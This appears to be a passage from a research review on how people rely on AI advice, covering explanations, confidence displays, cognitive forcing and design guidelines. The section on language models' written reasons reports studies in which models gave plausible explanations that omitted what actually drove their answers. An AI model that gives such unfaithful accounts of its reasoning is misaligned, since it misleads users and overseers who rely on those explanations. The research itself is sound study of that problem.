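Medicine is a natural place to look for complementarity because doctors and AI often have different information and second opinions are already normal. The results are mixed. Amin and colleagues cite a 2020 study of medical imaging in which AI helped, and a 2023 study by Nikhil Agarwal's team in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances.

They suggest that the harm comes from correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's opinion as new evidence even when it is based on evidence they have already used. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of a disease, or odds of 1 to 4, and a positive blood test multiplies the odds by four. The doctor sees the test and correctly arrives at odds of 1 to 1, or 50%. An AI that has looked only at the same test then reports that it points to the disease. The doctor multiplies by four again and arrives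 at 80%, although the AI has added no new evidence.

In their mathematical model, the benefit of an AI is the value of what it adds to the person's own information, minus the loss from using it badly. The outcome depends on how much their information overlaps:

- With little overlap, even a weak AI helps.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes people worse, and only a better one brings complementarity.
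- With a lot of overlap, the pair is never the best choice. The person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to decide alone.

This model is theoretical, and it assumes that doctors make one particular mistake. The radiologists in the mammography experiments made a different one by adopting the AI's errors. But the model does explain how an accurate AI can worsen a competent doctor's decisions, and it gives hospitals a practical reason to ask, before buying an AI, what it will see that the doctor doesn't.

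Doctors may also fail to use a good AI. A 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues tested doctors on written descriptions of difficult cases, which favour the AI because someone has already examined the patient and decided what to record. GPT-4 alone scored higher than both groups of doctors, yet the group with access to it reasoned hardly better than the group without.

Pooling independent opinions avoids this problem. In 2025 Nikolas Zöller's team used a rule, as in the neuroscience task, to combine diagnoses that doctors and language models had made separately for written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models. This suggests that a hospital could make better use of its doctors' judgment by collecting their diagnoses before they see the AI's, although someone would still need to take responsibility for the result.

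### When the AI is nearly always right

In the 2024 meta-analysis, human-AI pairs did worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI outperformed the person, and AI now outperforms people on many more tasks. As AI improves, it also leaves fewer errors for a person to correct. Suppose an AI gets 990 of 1,000 cases right. A skilled reviewer corrects 6 of its 10 errors but also wrongly overrules 1% of its right answers, or about 10. The pair gets about 986 right, four fewer than the AI alone.

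Amin and colleagues reach a similar result in their model, where a sufficiently capable AI does better alone, whatever the overlap, if people get no better at using it. That condition matters because, in this example, a reviewer who overruled only 0.5% of the AI's right answers would make the two together slightly better than the AI alone.

Accuracy may also be the wrong measure. If each of the reviewer's 6 corrections finds a missed cancer and each of the 10 mistakes leads to an unnecessary second test, a hospital may well prefer the pair, even though the reviewer lowers average accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues made this point in 2024 when they suggested scoring errors by their consequences.

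Differences in information may last longer than differences in ability. Hemmer and colleagues had to withhold the photograph from the AI to give people an advantage in pricing houses, and a current AI could look at it. But an estate agent who has visited the house knows how it smells and how loud the neighbours are, and a better model won't know these things unless someone records them.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds that complementarity can be measured only afterwards, and that current definitions don't specify how long it should last. A person and an AI that together outperformed the AI alone last year may no longer do so after an update, and nobody will notice unless the organisation keeps testing the person and the AI, both separately and together. Testing the person alone means taking the AI away for a while, which is harder to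 justify the more the work depends on it.

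## Whether explanations help people judge AI advice

Many computer scientists expected explanations to help people notice and correct an AI's mistakes. The 2024 meta-analysis found no average benefit, but explanations helped in some experiments.

In this section, an explanation is any information that comes with an AI's answer and describes how the AI reached it or gives reasons to think it is right.

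### The argument for explanations

The argument has four premises:

1. The explanation reflects how the AI reached its answer.
2. People read it and understand it.
3. It looks different when the answer is wrong.
4. People who see the difference reject the wrong answer.

Suppose an AI estimates the price of a New York apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. It adds the same amount for every bathroom, so its estimate is far too high. The four main kinds of explanation might look like this:

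| Kind | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Highlighted features | "Number of bathrooms" marked as the biggest influence on the price |
| Similar examples | Four other apartments with three bathrooms, and their prices |
| Simple transparent model | The whole formula, including $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot |
| Written reason | "Three bathrooms are rare in this area, and buyers pay extra for them" |

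The first three explanations contain a clue to the error. For instance, the similar apartments probably have more bedrooms, and the formula adds $700,000 for two bathrooms that a single occupant hardly needs. The written reason has no such clue, and an AI could write one just as convincing for almost any price.

### Seeing the whole model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) invented this apartment for the four experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which had 3,800 online participants. Their model was a simple formula, so showing it to people guaranteed the first premise. The formula used either two or eight features of an apartment. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only its predictions.

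In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised estimating the prices of ten apartments and learned the true price of each. They then estimated the prices of twelve more. Those given a model guessed its prediction and then saw it before making each estimate. People who were shown a two-feature formula guessed its predictions best, so they evidently understood it. But they followed it no more closely than other people followed an eight-feature model whose formula was hidden, even though copying the two-feature model would have made their estimates for ordinary apartments more accurate. For an apartment with three bathrooms, where the model's prediction was too high, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the prediction than people who couldn't.

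The second experiment cut all the prices to a tenth and gave the same results. In the third, people priced all the apartments before they saw the model, and the formula no longer did any harm.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the odd apartment because they were focused on the numbers in the formula. In the fourth experiment, they showed half of the 800 participants a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again made people worse at correcting the prediction when they didn't see the message. People who saw the message corrected the prediction more, and seeing the formula made no significant difference for them.

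People had a clue to the problem but failed to connect it with the apartment in front of them. The evidence of harm comes from very few apartments, and the one with three bathrooms was invented, so it has no true price. Estate agents might also have noticed the problem at once. Still, the results are good evidence against assuming that more openness can only help.

The experimenters used the formula to work out which apartments it would overprice. A transparent model may be more useful to people who have time to look for its weaknesses in advance than to people who have to decide about one case.

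### Good reasons for wrong answers

Most explanations are less complete than a formula and pick out some evidence for the AI's answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested such explanations on 1,626 online workers, using an AI about as accurate as the workers were. They judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in the reviews or a short written argument for the test questions.

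On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the highlights were right 88% of the time. People working with the AI were therefore more accurate than either alone, but the explanations did not improve their accuracy. The other two tasks gave the same result.

Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they encouraged people to accept the AI's answer in both cases. With book reviews, however, highlights improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot, so people soon learned to doubt it.

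Highlights can mislead. For example, the AI wrongly classed one of the book reviews as positive and highlighted its most favourable sentence, so someone who stopped reading there would miss the negative ending. Most mixed reviews contain a favourable sentence, so a program that looks for support for its answer will find some even when the answer is wrong, and the third premise then fails.

The experiment's design made the third premise false for the law questions. The researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option, right or wrong, in the same tone. These arguments didn't reflect how the AI chose its answers, so this part of the experiment can show how people respond to persuasive arguments, but not how they would respond to an AI's real reasons.

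The team also tried an "adaptive" explanation, which highlighted evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less on those reviews, but their overall accuracy did not improve. The AI was right on 18 of the 25 reviews where its confidence was lowest, so overruling it on all of them would have caused more errors than it fixed.

### When checking is cheap

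Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people accept an AI's wrong answers because checking them often takes as much effort as doing the task themselves. If so, an explanation should help when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

Five studies with 731 people tested whether explanations help people judge AI advice. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

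In the largest mazes, 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's choice of exit. In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25, the route made no clear difference. Writing the same route as directions ("left, up, right") did not help, even in the largest mazes, because people had to trace it themselves.

One further study included a version that made the error more obvious by turning the part of the route beyond the wall blue. People accepted none of the wrong answers in this version, though only 15 people saw it. Another study raised the payment for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents, which also reduced over-reliance. In the last study, people would give up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted route than for written directions, although 100 credits were worth only 10 cents.

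These results are good evidence that over-reliance is partly a choice about how much effort to make. But they depend on a convenient feature of the mazes, that every wrong answer came with a visibly broken route. The blue version is even less realistic, because an AI that can detect that its route crosses a wall could rule out that exit instead of recommending it.

### Verification in a maze, a scan and a source

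Fok and Weld propose that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. They list 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies and judge that the explanations allowed verification in five. In all five, people and the AI together outperformed either alone. This also happened in three of the other 24, but in those three the AI's answer and confidence were enough to produce the same result without an explanation.

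The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known. In a stronger test, independent judges who had not seen the results would rate how easy each explanation is to check.

A maze suits the rule well because a route takes much longer to find than to check. Suppose a person working alone solves 85 mazes out of 100 and takes two minutes over each, while an AI gets 80 right. If the person instead spends ten seconds checking each of the AI's routes, they work only on the 20 mazes it got wrong. If the checks are perfect, the expected total is 80 + 17 = 97 in about an hour instead of more than three, so the AI helps even though it is less accurate than the person.

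What an explanation needs to show depends on the question. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a valid route to one of them isn't enough to answer it. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit.

AI advice about a medical image is harder to check. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a radiologist has good reason to doubt it. But the diagnosis could still be right, and the radiologist has to read the scan from scratch to find out. If the AI highlights a suspicious spot inside the lung, the radiologist knows where to look but still has to judge whether the spot is cancer. Highlights can therefore reveal some bad reasoning but rarely confirm an answer. They are also of little use when the AI misses a cancer, because it has no suspicious spot to highlight.

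A cited source can settle a question of fact, but only if the source is reliable and the passage supports the claim. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and quotes a trusted encyclopedia confirming it, the reader can verify the answer in seconds. A prediction that a defendant will commit another crime can't be verified this way, because it depends partly on events that haven't happened yet.

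An explanation can help someone check an AI's answer even if it doesn't reflect how the AI reached that answer, just as a mathematical proof can convince a reader even if its author guessed the result before finding the proof. But such an explanation could mislead someone who wants to predict how the AI will handle the next case, or to find out whether it discriminates.

Being able to verify an AI's answer doesn't always keep people from relying on it too much. In the medium-sized mazes, highlighting the route did not clearly reduce over-reliance, even though the route was as easy to check as in the largest mazes.

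### Written reasons from language models

Language models usually give fluent reasons for their answers without being asked. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes three easily confused qualities of explanations. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer, *plausible* if people find it coherent, and *useful* if it helps them do what they set out to do.

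A language model's explanation can sound plausible but leave out what influenced its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions, preceded by examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models chose (A) more often, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found that newer models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, also left out things that had influenced them.

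Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how a chatbot's reasons for its answers affect the people who read them. They first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. These participants looked for sources and became suspicious when the chatbot contradicted itself. In the main experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions using prepared answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The answers varied in whether they were correct, whether they gave reasons and whether they linked to sources.

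Reasons made people rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, as in Bansal's experiments. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than reasons did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the reasons contradicted themselves. The evidence for this last result is weaker, because only 3 of the 12 sets of reasons for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and those three questions may have differed in other ways.

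In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) point out that people opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. They suggest that the benefit may have come more from the credibility of the linked sites than from what the pages contained. But credibility alone should have made wrong answers more convincing too, so at least some people probably read the pages and found the error. The experimenters had also checked that the sources were accurate, and users of a real chatbot can't assume that.

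### False trust

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested explanations on people who couldn't easily check the answers. They recruited high school graduates to judge an AI's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. One kind was the AI's "reasoning trace", the text it produced while working towards its answer.

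| What people saw with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Answer and reasons for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Answer and reasons for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

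Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided reasons persuade people without helping them judge answers, and that only reasons both for and against do help. The table only partly supports this. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, so people who saw traces told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw reasons for and against. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation (47.3%).

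People shown two-sided reasons accepted wrong answers least often. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point gap between the first and last rows could easily be due to chance. The AI was also wrong half the time by design, much more often than current models are on such problems.

People rated the one-sided reasons the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer (helpful 83.0% of the time), even though a different model had written them afterwards. The trace, which came from the AI that solved the problem, got the lowest rating, 56.5%. People evidently can't tell which explanation is faithful by how much it seems to explain, so user satisfaction is a poor way for a developer to choose one.

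### Evidence next to the answer

Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to judge eight claims with an AI fact-checker that made its evidence available in the same window as its answer. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged it false, and one of the two documents behind its verdict showed that the claim distorted a quotation about badly placed windmills. People could open both documents with a click, and then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

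One group saw a written reason for the AI's verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. All three groups relied on the AI to a similar extent. Across the groups, people used its verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong.

Nearly two-thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. The evidence was one click away, which probably explains much of the contrast with the 22% to 28% in Kim's experiment, although the tasks also differed. Among people who saw no written explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. People may therefore read a written explanation in place of some of the documents they could check it against.

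Every group could read the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence improved their decisions. Participants could also ask for more research without having to do any themselves, which made it easy to reject a verdict. Evidence can also mislead people, as when some participants trusted documents more because they contained statistics, even though the experimenters had removed the names of the sources.

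### Displays for operators

Human factors researchers have studied a related question, "display transparency", or how well a display shows an operator what an automatic system is doing and why. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed three levels of transparency, based on Endsley's account of situation awareness. A display at the first level shows the system's current state and plan. The second level adds the system's reasoning, and the third adds what it expects to happen and how uncertain that is.

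Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested these levels in 2016 with people who directed simulated unmanned vehicles. Software recommended a plan for each mission, but in three out of eight missions its first choice was wrong because it lacked information that the operator had, such as the commander's intentions. Operators made better choices with more transparent displays, without taking longer or having a higher workload. In a 2022 review of 17 studies, Koen van de Merwe and colleagues found broadly similar benefits for situation awareness and performance, usually with no increase in workload.

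In a 2013 driving simulator experiment by Tove Helldin and colleagues, some drivers saw a display of how well their automated car could cope with driving in snow. They took control faster than the others when necessary, even though they had spent less time looking at the road.

These results are more encouraging than those from experiments on AI advice, and the verification account may explain why. Mercado's operators could check the software's reasoning against facts it didn't have, while a reader of a highlighted review has only the review. Operators also need to know the system's state to take over from it, which is a different use of information from deciding whether to accept an answer. In a simulator, experimenters can also make sure the displayed reasoning matches what the software does, which nobody can yet guarantee for a language model's written reasons.

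### What to show with an answer

For a question of fact, a designer should show the passage that settles it next to the answer and name the source. A link to a long document lets users check the answer, but checking is slow, as it was with the written directions through the maze. The designer also has to test whether the passages support the answers, because users may assume that a quoted passage does.

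When an AI recommends one of several options, people need evidence about the alternatives as well as the recommended option. Showing reasons against the AI's answer is promising, but the evidence for doing so is weak because it comes mainly from one small experiment. The approach makes most sense when users can judge the opposing reasons, so it will often suit doctors better than patients.

When a prediction is based on a formula or on patterns in data, a warning that the case is unusual may help the user more than a list of the features that influenced the result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest, but did not test, hiding the formula until the user asks for it. People who want to audit the model could still see it.

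An AI agent's work needs a different kind of check. An agent that fixes a bug can show a test that failed before the change and passes after it. This is better evidence than an explanation of why the change should work. The user still has to check that the test covers the right behaviour, particularly if the agent wrote it.

Users sometimes have to act on an AI's answer before they can verify it, as with a prediction of whether a borrower will default. In such cases, a written explanation is likely to make the prediction more convincing without making it easier to judge. The AI's record on similar cases would be more useful, because users could at least see how often such predictions turn out to be right.

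## Confidence displays, prompts to think first, and design guidelines

A user who can't verify an AI's answer would decide better if they knew how likely it is to be right. Designers have tried displaying that likelihood, and have used prompts, second opinions and warnings to make people think harder about the answer. Many of these designs reduce over-reliance, but they improve decisions less often, usually because a person who doubts the AI has no better answer to give.

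### Alarms with more than two settings

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, so the operator can't tell a near-certain danger from an unlikely one. A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, shows how probable the danger is. In the earlier example, only 95 of 590 alarms were real. Suppose the system instead gives 110 red alarms, 70 of them real, and 480 yellow ones, 25 of them real. The sensor is no better, but the operator can now stop other work for a red alarm, which is real 64% of the time, and check a yellow one quickly.

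In 1988 Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz found that graded alarms could help people divide their attention between a tracking task and a monitoring task. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey later compared graded alarms with on-off ones. People trusted the graded alarms more, acted on them more often and did better at both tasks. Letting people check the raw data improved their responses to both kinds of alarm, but with on-off alarms, checking made them worse at the other task. More grades may help further, since Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk found in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that people made fewer wrong decisions with four grades than with two or three.

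Grading doesn't solve every problem with alarms. In four experiments with a cockpit traffic display, Colcombe found that grading did not make up for the harm that a more easily triggered alert did to people's other tasks. Grading may also be unhelpful when the aid is very reliable. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* tested a four-level aid for spotting dangerous bags on the subway. People did better with it at 80% reliability than at 70%, but worse again at 90%. With an aid that showed only "danger" or "safe", they kept improving as reliability rose. The study had only six people at each level of reliability, so this is weak evidence at most.

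### Ice on the aircraft

A pilot whose aircraft is icing up has little time to judge an aid's advice, and the wrong response can cause a stall. *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* compared 27 pilots on 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a display of the aircraft's condition, and nine had a display that recommended what to do. Accurate information from either display helped. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if the display gave recommendations.

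McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots would cope better if they could see changes in a decision aid's confidence. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an aid for detecting and handling ice. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

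Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, which probably explains much of the benefit. The aircraft's behaviour gave pilots independent evidence about the advice, and low confidence gave them a reason to look for that evidence.

### Why better calibration may not improve decisions

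In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had 72 online workers use eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, the workers judged 40 more. In each, they made their own prediction first, then chose between it and the AI's. Some also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

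The confidence scores improved calibration. People who saw them chose the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people who saw no scores chose it about equally often at every confidence level. Yet the scores did not make final answers more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. Suppose a person and an AI each judge 100 cases:

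| | AI right | Person right, with the same weaknesses | Person right, with extra knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cases where the AI is confident | 45 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 cases where the AI is unsure | 28 | 26 | 38 |

A person has well-calibrated trust if they follow the AI when it is confident and decide alone when it isn't. If they have the same weaknesses as the AI, they get 45 cases right by following it and 26 by deciding alone. The total of 71 is two fewer than the AI gets by itself. If they have extra knowledge about the hard cases, they get 38 right when deciding alone, which raises the total to 83.

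Zhang and colleagues tried to give people an advantage over the AI by hiding marital status from it, but the AI was almost as accurate without that information, and hiding it made no significant difference. With nine people in each of eight conditions, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a slight gain in accuracy.

Poorly calibrated confidence can improve people's decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a study in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been. This makes sense if people underuse a good AI's advice, as Berger and colleagues found. But exaggerating confidence is risky, because it would do harm wherever people already rely on the AI too much.

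### Language models that express doubt

Chatbots seldom show a confidence score, so users have to judge from the wording how likely an answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information gets lost this way. In the experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was right. The experimenters compared these estimates with the probability that the model assigned to its answer, which users normally can't see.

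People overestimated how often the models were right, particularly on multiple-choice questions. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, people's estimates were higher for the right one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's own probability was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

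Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" with a low probability. In these cases, people's estimates were more accurate, but their own answers to the questions were not. As in Zhang's experiment, this was because most participants knew little about the subjects. When they overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right 39% of the time on the same questions.

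Small changes of wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer that began with each of these phrases:

| Opening words | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

A developer who wants a phrase to mean "right about 70% of the time" therefore has to test it on users.

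Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, studied how people respond when an AI expresses doubt. They had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions using any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", while others saw an impersonal version, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

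First-person doubt raised overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. The impersonal version raised it to 67.9%, which could be due to chance. People with no AI at all got 74.2%. The share of correct final answers depended heavily on whether the AI was right:

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never expressed doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without doubt | 92.2% | 43.6% |
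| First-person group, answers with doubt | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without doubt | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answers with doubt | 83.1% | 48.0% |

The experimenters added doubt at random, so it did not indicate which answers were wrong. It helped because it made people more careful and the AI was wrong so often. In the first-person group, doubt lowered performance by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 when the AI was wrong. If those rough estimates held for other systems, random doubt would stop helping once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. For doubt to help with a more accurate AI, the AI has to express it mainly where it is likely to be wrong.

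Doubt expressed in the first person by the system also made people less willing to use it again. Their average rating fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, which gives companies a commercial reason to make their chatbots sound sure.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested more detailed displays on 192 people, using similar medical questions. One display gave a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another gave a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third coloured uncertain words red. Colouring the words made people agree with the AI more. Scoring each step made them less likely to search the internet or open the links. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

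More detail may have made the AI seem to have already checked its own work. The word scores are also easy to misread, because they measure how probable each word was, not whether the claim is true. A model may give a correct word a low score because a synonym was also likely, and give a false date a high score. The three displays calculated and drew uncertainty in different ways, so the experiment can't show that the level of detail alone caused the differences.

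### Making people think first

People can easily ignore an AI's expressed doubt, whereas cognitive forcing makes them think before they can accept its answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three cognitive forcing designs on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose an ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that sometimes made bad suggestions. One design hid the AI's suggestion until the person clicked to see it, another asked for the person's own decision first and then let them change it, and the third made people wait for the suggestion.

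People over-relied on the AI less with these designs than with ordinary ones that showed the suggestion and supporting information at once. They still over-relied somewhat, and when the AI was wrong, they did worse than people who had no AI. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to a design's effectiveness here too.

The designs mostly benefited people with a high "need for cognition", the personality trait of enjoying hard thinking. People who dislike hard thinking gained less, though they might seem to need the prompt most. Asking people to think also can't give them knowledge they lack. *Does More Advice Help?* lists cognitive forcing among the methods that can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

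*To Rely or Not to Rely?* reports a similar result for language models. As Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) describe it in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, the study had 400 participants solve logic problems or estimate quantities from images. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw uncertain words highlighted, and some had to work out the answer from advice that only implied it. Each method reduced over-reliance in at least some cases but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the AI inappropriately.

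### Second opinions

A second opinion gives people new information as well as a reason to think. *Does More Advice Help?* tested this by asking participants to classify 20 film reviews as positive or negative with help from an AI that classified 15 of them correctly. In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants also saw another person's judgement of each review.

They accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI but rejected more right ones, so their accuracy did not change significantly. When the second opinion disagreed with the AI, people relied on the AI less whether it was right or wrong. In a further experiment with 516 people, some second opinions supposedly came from another AI, and this made little difference.

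These second opinions were often poor. In one condition, the other people agreed with the AI on only 30% of the reviews. Since the AI was right 75% of the time, they could have been right on at most 55%. A hospital that asks an experienced specialist for a second opinion should expect better results.

In the last experiment, 336 people could request a second opinion. Having the option did not slow people down on average. Those who used it at least once over-relied on the AI less without under-relying more, but only if the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This result is weaker evidence than the randomized comparisons because people chose whether to ask.

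### Warnings about made-up content

The easiest measure to add is a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", meant to protect users from hallucinations, which are plausible statements that a language model has made up. Blanchard and colleagues conclude in their review that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined. In a randomised trial by Yavuz Selim Kıyak's team, medical students who saw the ChatGPT warning took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who didn't. In another experiment, people became more sceptical of AI in general, but particular false claims influenced them as much as before.

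A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help people decide which answers to check. Describing where an AI tends to fail seems to work better. Ángel Cabrera and colleagues found in 2023 that such descriptions helped people spot errors in three kinds of task.

Legal cases suggest that knowing AI can make mistakes is not enough to make people check its output. Lawyers have a professional duty to check their citations, and the dangers of invented citations have been in the news since 2023. Yet a public database listed 1,434 legal cases involving hallucinated material by May 2026. A warning may not protect the company behind a chatbot either. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

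### From findings to guidelines

Designers rarely have time to read these experiments, so several organisations have written guidelines for them. Saleema Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft published 18 of the best known in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019). They collected more than 150 recommendations from research and industry, merged overlapping ones, and tried the merged list on existing products. Then 49 design practitioners looked for examples of each guideline being followed or broken in 20 popular products, such as navigation apps and voice assistants. Experts helped choose between the original and revised wordings.

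The guidelines follow the order in which someone uses a product. At the start, designers should make clear what the system can do and how well. During use, the system should show information relevant to the task. When it is wrong, users should be able to dismiss or correct it easily and find out why it acted as it did. Over time, it should adapt cautiously and notify users of changes.

The study showed that designers could understand these guidelines and apply them to many products. It did not test whether following them makes users rely on AI more appropriately.

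The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), an association with over 3,000 members, makes 11 recommendations in *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*. Seven are for uses that affect safety, such as flying and healthcare. They are more like proposed laws than design advice, and their evidence varies:

| Rule | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Show the system's confidence and how well it can handle the situation | Experiments, including McGuirl and Sarter's, though effects on accuracy vary |
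| Explain each output | Experiments with mixed results; HFES cites favourable ones |
| Identify the sources of information | Experiments support showing accurate sources |
| Train users again after every update | Experiments show that updates can harm teamwork; retraining each time is a judgement |
| Test the system with realistic users and conditions | Expert judgement, backed by experiments in which people and AI did worse together than expected |
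| Label invented content as "fiction" or "fake", and treat violations as fraud | Policy judgement; HFES cites no study |
| Make developers liable for how their systems perform | Policy judgement, based partly on research into what users can compensate for |

The other HFES recommendations, such as timely alerts, a safe state to fall back on and certification for autonomous systems, draw mainly on engineering practice and expert judgement. Some rules, such as providing a safe fallback, are sensible without support from a randomised trial. But explaining each output seems just as obvious, and it can increase over-reliance.

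The case for testing with users is particularly strong. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2026 trial in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The language models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their ordinary resources, and testing the models alone would have missed this problem.

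### Redesigning a medical assistant

Suppose that a clinic's staff ask an AI assistant 100 questions a day, such as whether a patient can take two medicines together. It gets 90 right. Each answer is a long, confident paragraph above a general warning, and staff spend a minute on it. The clinic could redesign the assistant in five steps, with these invented but plausible times:

| Change | Extra staff time per day | Running total |
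|---|---|---|
| Existing design | – | 100 minutes |
| Put the answer first and cut the padding, saving 10 seconds each time | −17 minutes | 83 minutes |
| Show the relevant passage from the official drug information, which takes 15 seconds to read | +25 minutes | 108 minutes |
| Express doubt about 20 answers, which staff look up independently for 2 minutes each | +40 minutes | 148 minutes |
| On the 5 riskiest of those, ask for the staff member's own answer first, taking 1 minute | +5 minutes | 153 minutes |
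| Let staff ask a pharmacist, which they do twice a day for 3 minutes, occupying two people | +12 minutes | 165 minutes |

The passages need checking before release, because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, citations can increase trust even when they give weak support.

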